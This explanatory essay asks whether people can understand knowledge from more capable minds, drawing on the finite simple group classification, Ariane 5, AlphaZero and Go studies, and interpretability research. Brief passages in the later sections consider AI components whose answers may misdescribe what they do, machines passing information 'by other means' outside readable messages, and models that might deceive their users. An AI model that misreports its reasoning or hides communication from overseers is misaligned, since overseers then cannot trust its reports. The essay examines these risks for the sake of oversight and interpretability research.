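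The length of training varied little between fields. People made their first invention at about 29 in nearly every field, although patents for drugs had 2.91 inventors on average and those for amusement devices only 1.41. Jones's explanation assumes that people compare careers before choosing one. If a field demanded many more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it. In the long run, inventors in all fields would therefore study for about the same time, and those in fields with more to learn would each learn a smaller part of it.

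This makes shared understanding more fragile, because very few people may understand some parts. Jones cites a history of the microprocessor in which Ted Hoff had the original idea, but he and his colleague Stan Mazor didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. If machines produced new knowledge much faster than people do, we would need many more specialists to follow it, and at some point we would run out of people.

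### The Enormous Theorem

Mathematics is a stricter test than aircraft or pencils, because a proof is supposed to convince readers by letting them follow its reasoning. The largest proof that people have produced mainly by hand is about symmetry. A cube of a single colour can be rotated in 24 ways that leave it looking the same, and together these rotations form a finite group. Some groups can be broken down into smaller ones. Those that can't are called simple, and other finite groups are built from them much as molecules are built from atoms.

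The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) reports that the original proof took up 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. More than 100 mathematicians wrote them, in about 500 articles, nearly all between 1950 and the early 1980s.

Most of this work went into showing that the list leaves nothing out. Mathematicians supposed that some simple group was missing and considered the smallest such group. Every smaller simple group was already on the list, so they knew a great deal about how the missing group could be built. They then divided the possibilities into cases and showed in each that no such group existed.

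In 1972 the American mathematician Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for doing this. It specified which cases existing papers covered, which remained open and where he expected trouble. Mathematicians who were there told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had seemed good but completely unrealistic. Still, a young researcher could now work on one case without mastering the others, much as an engine designer can work without mastering the wing. By 1976 some of the leading contributors felt that the work was nearly finished.

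Unlike the pencil, the proof needed somebody in charge. Gorenstein assigned tasks and tracked progress, and colleagues called him the project's "CEO". Remmert and Waldecker think someone else might eventually have taken on the role, or several people might have shared it. But they argue that hundreds of results don't make a proof without a strategy to organise them, and that this takes at least one person with an overview of the whole proof.

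Even so, the proof had a gap when Gorenstein announced in 1981 that it was finished. One difficult case, the "quasithin" groups, had only a partial, unpublished treatment. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two books totalling about 1,300 pages. The Klein Project's *the enormous theorem* quotes Aschbacher's careful announcement that "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem". So experts can believe for years that every part of a proof has someone who understands it, even when one part does not.

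### Does anybody understand it?

The mathematician E. Brian Davies wrote in 2005 that the proof, as people then envisaged it, "would not be comprehensible to any single individual". Ronald Solomon, who spent his career studying it, told Scientific American in 2015 that he didn't know whether anyone had read all of it. But in a comment on the website of *Plus*, a mathematics magazine, Solomon objected to the statement that nobody completely understands the proof. He argued that John Thompson, Aschbacher and Richard Lyons understand it at least as well as Gorenstein did, and that he and Smith come "pretty close".

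These remarks are compatible if someone can understand the proof without having read every page. Solomon was defending an overall perspective, which means knowing what the cases are, why they cover everything and what sort of argument settles each one. In 2011 he, Aschbacher, Lyons and Smith published a 350-page outline of the proof, about a thirtieth or a fortieth of its full length. Someone who has mastered the outline understands the proof at one level. She could explain why it works and probably guess where an error would do the most damage, but she would have to trust other people about most of the details.

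This understanding can also disappear. Scientific American reported that the four authors, then aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Solomon lamented that most people use the theorem as a black box, without looking inside. He and Lyons have been continuing a project Gorenstein started to rewrite the proof in a shorter, more orderly form, and ten volumes have now appeared. They have had some trouble recruiting successors, because many younger mathematicians regard the job as done. If nobody understood the proof, the theorem would still be true and people could still use it.

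### Twelve hundred hours of computing

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. No mathematician could check all of their proof by hand. The proof took 1,200 hours on three computers, according to a history that Remmert and Waldecker cite.

The strategy is easy to follow, and it also begins with a smallest exception. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could remove that country, use four colours for the smaller map that remains, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries that the map can't contain for reasons of this general kind, and showed that every map must contain at least one of them, so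 no map needs five colours. Most of the arrangements require much longer arguments than the one for three neighbours, and the computers had to work through them.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He said that nobody can survey the argument, so our confidence in it rests partly on evidence that the computers worked properly, as it would in an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being easy to survey isn't part of what makes it a proof. The classification of simple groups gives Teller some support, since anyone who accepts it also relies on evidence about other people's reliability.

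Better checking has since removed most of the doubt. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program called a proof assistant verified every logical step, including the computer's share of the work. But this did little to explain why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the proof reflected people's wish to understand and had little to do with whether the theorem was true. Someone who checked all the arrangements herself might still have that wish. The proof is hard to verify because it is long, but it is unsatisfying because it consists of so many separate reasons with no simpler idea behind them. Machine-written proofs may have the same fault.

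### Ninety-nine authors

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that most expert knowledge depends on other people in this way. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that reported an experiment on short-lived particles. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many contributors to such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. Hardwig thought we could say either that each physicist knows the result, even though she lacks most of the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it. If each physicist knows it, he pointed out, then people can know things they don't fully understand.

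Hardwig argued that it is rational to depend on others like this, because a person who insisted on checking everything herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right experts. In a later paper he added that such trust depends on the experts' character as well as their skill, since they must be honest, careful and aware of the limits of what they know.

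If he is right, people could know a great deal that a greater mind had discovered, as long as they had good reason to trust it. They would be like the mathematicians who use the classification as a black box, relying on the theorem without understanding why the list has 26 exceptions. But trust would be harder to justify. A physicist can judge a colleague's honesty from long acquaintance and what other colleagues say, whereas only other machines could vouch for a mind that had no peers.

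### Thirty-seven seconds

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight. That July, an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its movements, one of them a backup. Each ran a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed the routine to keep running in case a countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not, but the engineers left it in because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

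The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Engineers had protected four of the seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way. They left the other three unprotected to avoid overloading the computer, reasoning that those three could never grow too large. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition the number became too large for the format.

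The rest followed from decisions that had each seemed sensible. The designers had assumed that an error would come from a random hardware fault, so they made a unit shut down when it detected one and leave the work to its twin. But the twin was running the same program on the same flight, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

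The engineers had understood the conversion, the shutdown rule and the new trajectory, but nobody had considered the three together. The project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification, and tests of the full system used simulated units in place of real ones. The board noted that there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption about the three variables.

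The accident also counts in favour of shared understanding. The board had a complete explanation within about six weeks. Searchers recovered both units and read their memories, simulations reproduced the failure, and the board could still find out why the engineers had left the number unprotected. People often come to understand such an interaction only after it has caused a disaster, which is tolerable when they can bear the losses and learn from the wreckage.

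### Colleagues who can be questioned

Sullivan's argument applies to greater minds only if their parts resemble the parts of a firm. In the firms he described, the parts that think are people, so another person with similar training can usually learn what one of them has worked out. The work may be badly documented, but each piece is small enough for one person to understand. When the group theorists grew old, Inna Capdeboscq, a younger mathematician who had taken one of Solomon's classes, could help complete the new version of the proof. She could ask him about any step that puzzled her.

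Nothing guarantees that an artificial mind's work would divide into pieces that people can understand. Suppose a machine proves a theorem in 15,000 pages. If the proof divides into 500 papers of thirty pages, each with a clear statement of what it establishes, people can split it among themselves as they did with the classification of finite simple groups. But if every page depends on the details of hundreds of others, they can't, and adding more mathematicians won't help. People have to keep the pieces of their work small, but a machine that could hold the whole proof in its working memory would not have to.

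People aren't always willing or able to explain themselves either. Employees hide mistakes, and experts often can't say how they do what they do. An auditor may question everyone at a fraudulent company and learn very little, but she has some idea of what they might be hiding and why, because she knows what people want. Read noted that none of the people who help make a pencil do so because they want one, and supposed that they worked for the goods and services they needed. A component of an artificial mind may have no motives, or none that the auditor would think of, and it may be unable to answer questions. If engineers train it to answer, she still has to find out whether its answers describe what it does.

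In other respects, artificial parts are easier to study than colleagues. Engineers can copy a component, run it a million times on slightly different inputs, or remove it to see what stops working, which a company can't do with an employee. They might also build a system out of many smaller ones that send each other messages in English. That system would be much closer to Sullivan's firm, and people could read the messages as investigators read a company's emails. They would still have to check that the messages meant the same to the machines as to people, and that nothing important passed between the machines by other means.

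## Experiments that teach people what machines have learned

Students could learn what the group theorists knew by asking them questions, but AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, can't answer questions. Like AlphaGo Zero in Go, it learned from the rules alone and became far stronger than any human. Whatever it learned about chess is stored in the weights of a neural network, so people have to extract that knowledge before they can learn it.

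*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that different minds in the same environment will arrive at similar concepts. The finding leaves open whether AlphaZero also has useful concepts that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

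### Finding a concept that has no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version appeared in 2023 as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

For each chess position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers searched, produces 16,384. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

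To find directions that mattered, they used the program's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues looked for weights v that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every step t:

v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

z<sup>+</sup> stands for the layer's numbers in the chosen line and z<sup>−</sup> for those in the rejected one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and two moves in they were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. A direction with weights 0, 1 and 0 gives scores of 5 and 3, so it passes at that step. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Of the directions that passed, the method favoured those that used few of the numbers, on the grounds that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

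They applied this to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. The difference between the versions was probably something the program had learned late in training.

Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or already familiar, so they filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. As the student, they used an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

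The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and counted the independent patterns in each set. In layer 19, the grandmasters' games produced 7,857 patterns and AlphaZero's produced 8,269. The researchers kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than those from human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

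The novelty filter compares games, so it can show that people seldom play a certain way, but not that they lack the concept. A grandmaster may know an idea and avoid it because it is risky or exhausting to play against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles of some kind. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

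| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 per cent, which doesn't follow from the scores. Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two.

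Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that error seems too small for the counts they report. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts once, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still evidence of improvement, but weaker than the published figure suggests.

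It is harder to tell whether the players improved because they learned the concepts, since the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no control group. One group of grandmasters could have spent the same time studying random AlphaZero positions, and another could have tried both batches of puzzles with no lesson in between. Without these comparisons, we can't rule out that the players noticed the answers tended to be odd and started looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

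In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move from Black, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move left a hole in front of Black's king. Several moves later, the hole allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and slowly build an advantage. The same sacrifice would lose without it. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

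Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas, but the way they fitted together surprised the grandmaster. So this concept was unfamiliar to people, though not untranslatable. Yet Schut and colleagues admit they can't say exactly what its puzzles have in common. Players may therefore have learned to apply something that nobody can yet state. That counts as prediction, but understanding at a level also requires being able to explain, which the scores didn't measure.

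### Go after 2016

The game of Go offers a much larger sample, though not from a designed experiment. In March 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Strong programs became freely available the next year, and professionals began to study with them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move using KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. If KataGo's best move had a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move had 52 per cent, the player scored 97 out of 100. Scores were nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that another research group put the gain at about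 two percentage points in less than two years, after which it levelled off. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

The same review describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the programs caused the change. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect.

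Players also became more inventive. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. This move should come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 it started coming earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves in the same part of the game. Afterwards they were about 0.09 points worse.

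The players might just have been memorising. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched such a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that they are copying its solutions. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in five ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
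- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence with no precedent, but players had also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. These were better too.
- They counted only novel moves that differed from the program's choice, and novelty still rose.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the change, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. The trend hardly moved.

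This rules out the crudest kind of copying, memorising whole openings, but it is weaker evidence against copying smaller pieces. Go players learn standard sequences for a corner of the board that they can use whatever is happening elsewhere. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge after the third move but later contain the same run of five moves, at different points. A player who had memorised a better corner sequence from a program could therefore play well in a position that was new as a whole. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the sole explanation, which seems right.

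Beheim's longer record also makes the change look smaller. He compared the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018 and then settled back to its earlier pace of change. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1920s and 1930s had transformed the opening without machines. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, which cover the first sixty moves, because players can keep their first two moves and continue in new ways.

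Beheim finds it encouraging that later programs, which taught themselves without human games, still arrived at openings much like those people already used. He adds that AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and "a totally alien game" to players of the feudal era. If he is right, how strange a machine's thinking seems depends partly on how far our own thinking has advanced when we encounter it.

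Professionals learned enough from the programs to play better against one another, but they remain far weaker than the programs. Beheim reports that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Professionals have not been able to learn most of what makes the programs stronger.

### Words for things only a machine can see

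Schut and colleagues did not need to name AlphaZero's concepts because grandmasters can learn from examples. Been Kim, who worked on that study, argues in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people will often need names. The paper starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That label encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to check.

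They also think new words would settle at a useful level of abstraction. People don't have a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because they would hardly ever use it, and they have only a few words as vague as "thing". A word like "doomscroll" stays in use because it is specific enough to be informative and comes up often.

One objection to inventing words for machines' concepts is that people can always describe those concepts at greater length in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one, with no way to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their reply shows that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support their paper's title, because if a long description is always available, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. However,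 people can hold only so much in mind at once, so without a short name they may be unable to reason with the idea at all.

Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts. The researchers instead expect machines' concepts to diverge from ours once machines surpass people, because a machine that can do what we can't presumably knows things we don't. The Go openings suggest that this won't be true of every concept.

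A language model holds a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers add an invented word with its own list, and train only that list, using examples of the responses the word should produce. Their words for response length and variety convey human concepts to the machine. Only their third word, for what the model itself rates as a good response, conveys a concept from the machine to people, which is this section's subject.

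In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to define their new words. A model defined one word, trained on incorrect answers, as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such definitions by putting them into prompts in place of the words and measuring whether the model behaved the same way.

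Some definitions worked without making sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) retells one case, in which a model had learned a word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. The prompt "Give me a lack answer" did make its responses much shorter. Like the clerk with his card, someone who uses "lack" this way gets the right result but can't say why. The check can't detect this because it measures whether the machine understands the definition. To find out whether people understand it, researchers would have to give them the word and some examples, then ask them to sort new cases.

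### Teachers that do the pupil's work

A good teacher notices what a particular pupil has misunderstood and can adapt to it, unlike a word or a puzzle that is the same for every learner. Kim, Hewitt, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models could do this for their users. In what they called agentic interpretability, the model infers what the user knows and, over a conversation, helps her understand how the model thinks. They accepted that this suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive.

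A full test would check whether a person could learn something from a model that no one knew before, and then use it without the model's help. Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested the easier question of whether people learn ordinary skills. The results are discouraging when the model only helps people do a task rather than teaching them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports large experiments in arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI assistant. Once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one, particularly if they had used it to get direct answers. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs. They played better with AI assistance, but in later rounds without it, they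 averaged only 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The design of the assistant seems to matter a good deal. *AIfred* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Alfred, a robotic desk assistant designed to support learning, on a maths assignment. With help, the two groups scored about the same, 7.3 out of 10 with ChatGPT and 6.7 with Alfred. On a second problem without help, the ChatGPT group fell to 4.4, while the Alfred group scored 7.0. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing machine teaching, but it measured learning only over a short period, and the mathematics was already in human textbooks.

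Educational researchers call the trade-off between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) recounts that making people work harder can lower their scores at first but improve what they remember and can apply later. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had to commit to a move before they saw AlphaZero's, which may be one reason the lessons worked.

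Learners can also be wrong about whether they have learned anything. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how they work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. When a machine supplies a fluent explanation, learners don't have to attempt their own, which would have shown them what they didn't understand.

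The evidence that AI makes this worse is less clear. In the disc game, people's sense of how well they had done correlated only moderately with their actual scores, at 0.41 for those who used AI and 0.43 for those who played without it. But a correlation wouldn't reveal a general rise in confidence, because it would stay the same if everyone who used the assistant overrated themselves by the same amount.

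### Away from the board

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check than science or medicine. A stronger program graded the answers in both the chess and the Go studies, so strictly speaking people learned to agree with a machine. This matters little in a game, because anyone who doubts the machine's move can play it out and see who wins. But if a program taught radiologists to recognise an early sign of disease that no textbook mentions, they might learn within a week to read scans exactly as it does, then wait ten years to find out whether the patients they flagged became ill. In economic policy, people might never agree on which outcome showed that the machine was right.

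Chess also gives the human and the machine the same 64 squares and the same pieces. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has to assume that two minds divide up what they observe in the same way, and the rules of chess guarantee this. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's continuation knows what each move is, even if he doesn't understand the plan. A machine that works on proteins or financial markets might divide its subject into parts that the people learning from it don't recognise, and they would have to learn those parts first.

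Finally, the grandmasters studied continuations taken directly from AlphaZero's search, the same ones that had led it to its moves. But when a language model explains an answer, it writes new text, which may describe a different process from the one that produced the answer. A person could learn that explanation, pass a test on it, and still be wrong about how the model works.

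## What researchers find inside today's neural networks

Researchers can check a model's explanation of its answer by looking inside the model for the process that produced that answer. They can measure and change every value in it exactly, an advantage that Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to a physicist being able to see and move every atom at will. But researchers usually can't say how a network does what it does, because nobody designed its method.

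Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A full record of the computation would list billions of multiplications and additions, none of them about France. Someone who read the whole list would not learn how the model produced the answer, just as a technician who measured every transistor in Marr's cash register would not discover that it adds.

Mechanistic interpretability looks for a coarser description of a network, in which some quantities stand for things like "France" or "capital city". The steps in this description also have to match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this match explanatory faithfulness.

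### More features than neurons

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single one, such as volcanoes. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents and uses. A network usually represents a feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across many neurons, as AlphaZero does with chess concepts.

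The superposition hypothesis explains the jumble. It says that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns. For example, two neurons can store three features:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Volcanoes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Scoring works as it did for AlphaZero's concepts, with the numbers in the table as weights. If a text is only about France, France scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If the text is about France and volcanoes, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two features scores only 0.5. If all three subjects are present, the activations cancel out to zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who studied only the first neuron would also find that it responded to all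 three subjects, and might conclude that it meant nothing.

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, and the weights connecting them, that together do one identifiable job. For example, a circuit might combine "France" with "capital city" to produce "Paris".

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper that contains the most famous complete explanation of a network. The researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock on an ordinary clock.

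The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one layer. It had 512 neurons and, judging by its published dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all of the others right too.

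When the researchers examined the weights and activations, they found values that rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They worked out that the network was using trigonometry:

1. It places each number a on a circle at an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the point by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. This amounts to turning the first point by the angle of the second. Going past 113 causes no difficulty, because the circle starts again by itself.
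3. For every possible answer c, it turns the point back by c's angle and takes the cosine, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other.

Using only one value of k would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. If k is 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

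Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by intervening. Removing any of the five waves from the output greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing everything except the five waves cut the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas their explanation predicted, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change accuracy. This is close to the test Geiger and colleagues proposed, because a change to the simple description correctly predicts the effect of a change to the network.

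The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the other 79 neurons fit it less well. Researchers in this field use "fully understood" even when a little remains unexplained.

The explanation also showed why the network improved so suddenly. The circuit for rotating points had been forming since about pass 1,400, while the scores on unseen sums stayed poor. The scores jumped only when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Someone who watched only the scores would have seen no sign of the circuit for thousands of passes.

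### Three years later

Researchers have few explanations this complete for much larger networks. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought researchers would have to automate it for larger models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the network's algorithm "completely understandable" but notes that this kind of trigonometry is specific to clock addition. Even a slight change to the task can make the analysis harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that some other operations on the same clock have no neat formula for researchers to look for.

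Networks also differ in how they solve the original task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings produced different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. Researchers were still studying clock addition in February 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces the waves, but only in a two-layer network.

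### What the extracted features leave out

For large models, researchers usually settle for an automatically extracted list of features. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes in detail. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training rewards it for rebuilding them accurately with few nonzero values. Given the two neurons above, it should find the directions for France, volcanoes and chess without researchers specifying them in advance.

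Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variation in the activations it can rebuild, but this measure can be very misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders that captured 99.96 per cent of the variation in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. But a single direction carried about 99.9 per cent of that variation, and the autoencoders rebuilt it almost perfectly while missing 33 per cent of the rest. Across the models tested, the standard autoencoders missed between 12 and 33 per cent of the remaining variation.

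Rebuilding a model's activations from features can also fail to reproduce its behaviour. When OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations in 2024 with ones rebuilt from 16 million features, the model was still capable, but its performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. If the same thing happens with a mind more capable than ours, the features may miss the abilities that set it apart from us.

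The share of features that people can label is harder to determine. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows a procedure in which a language model receives examples of text that activate a feature, then predicts how strongly other examples will activate it. The procedure is applied to 200 randomly chosen features. Researchers score the predictions, and the share of features that pass depends on where they set the pass mark. A high score also doesn't show that a person would understand the feature, because a language model made the predictions.

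In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a method for tracing how features produce a particular answer gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the method captured only part of the mechanism.

There is also some doubt that the features are real. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In one case, only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If features were like chemical elements, two careful searches should find nearly the same ones. This mismatch suggests that a list of features depends partly on the autoencoder that produced it. A feature that nobody can label might be an alien concept, or it might be something that another autoencoder would divide differently.

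### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Another approach is to look only for things the model could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's chance of saying it, next or later in the text. They averaged this over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to say the word from its use in one sentence. This gave each word a direction in the activations. At most points in the middle layers, the words with the strongest directions form a short list that a person can read and recognise as relevant.

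When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, changing nothing else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

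The researchers call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

The model's workspace is small. About 25 word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words are in the workspace at any point. But the workspace has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and split its representation of each candidate into two parts. The workspace part held 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the other part held the rest. Swapping the workspace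 part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when the researchers swapped the other part.

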